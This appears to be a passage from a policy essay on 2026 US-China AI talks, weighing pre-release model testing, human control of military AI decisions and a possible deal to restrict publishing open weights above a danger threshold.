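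Testing before release is more relevant. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). If Chinese and American officials used similar tests for hacking and biology abilities, they could at least agree on which weights were dangerous. Chinese regulators had no routine tests for these abilities in mid-2026, so even exchanging methods could change what they noticed before a release.

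The meeting in Shenzhen nine days later produced less. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) sums up how the two presidents differed. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but he announced no agreement on publishing weights. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" and said the best defence was for American companies to stay ahead.

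None of this suggests that a deal on open weights was close. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had already warned in September that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China's goals were also unclear. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, complained that China had not publicly set an agenda for the talks, which let the United States choose many of the subjects.

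OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their best models closed for years while Chinese companies went on publishing theirs, so Chinese developers don't automatically copy American restraint. This is only weak evidence against the idea that China would follow a US limit, because the American companies were protecting their sales and nobody offered Beijing anything in return for holding back.

Beijing would have reasons to refuse a formal offer as well. Open weights bring China more influence than they bring the United States, whose strongest companies sell closed models, so China would lose more from an equal ban. Beijing might also suspect that Washington wanted to protect American companies from cheap competition, as many Americans suspected of Anthropic.

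A narrow agreement would be easier to accept. The two governments could let companies publish almost all models and block only those that exceeded an agreed danger threshold in hacking or biology. China would keep most of the benefits of openness, and its officials already worry about attacks on Chinese systems. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, because either government could download a published model and test it, whereas a treaty limiting secret training would need inspectors in data centres. However, neither government could easily prove who was behind an anonymous leak, and companies in other countries, such as France or India, could still publish models above the threshold.

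China's draft export controls would give it the legal means to carry out such a deal. The United States would still need a law, and its terms would affect the negotiations. An unconditional ban on publishing dangerous weights would benefit Beijing without requiring it to promise anything. A ban that took effect only when China adopted a similar one would give American negotiators something to offer, but American companies could publish in the meantime. A temporary limit that expired unless China joined would be a compromise. If an American company was about to publish a frontier model, the limit would delay publication by some months, and Beijing would know that the restraint would end without a deal. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where tariffs were the main unfinished business.
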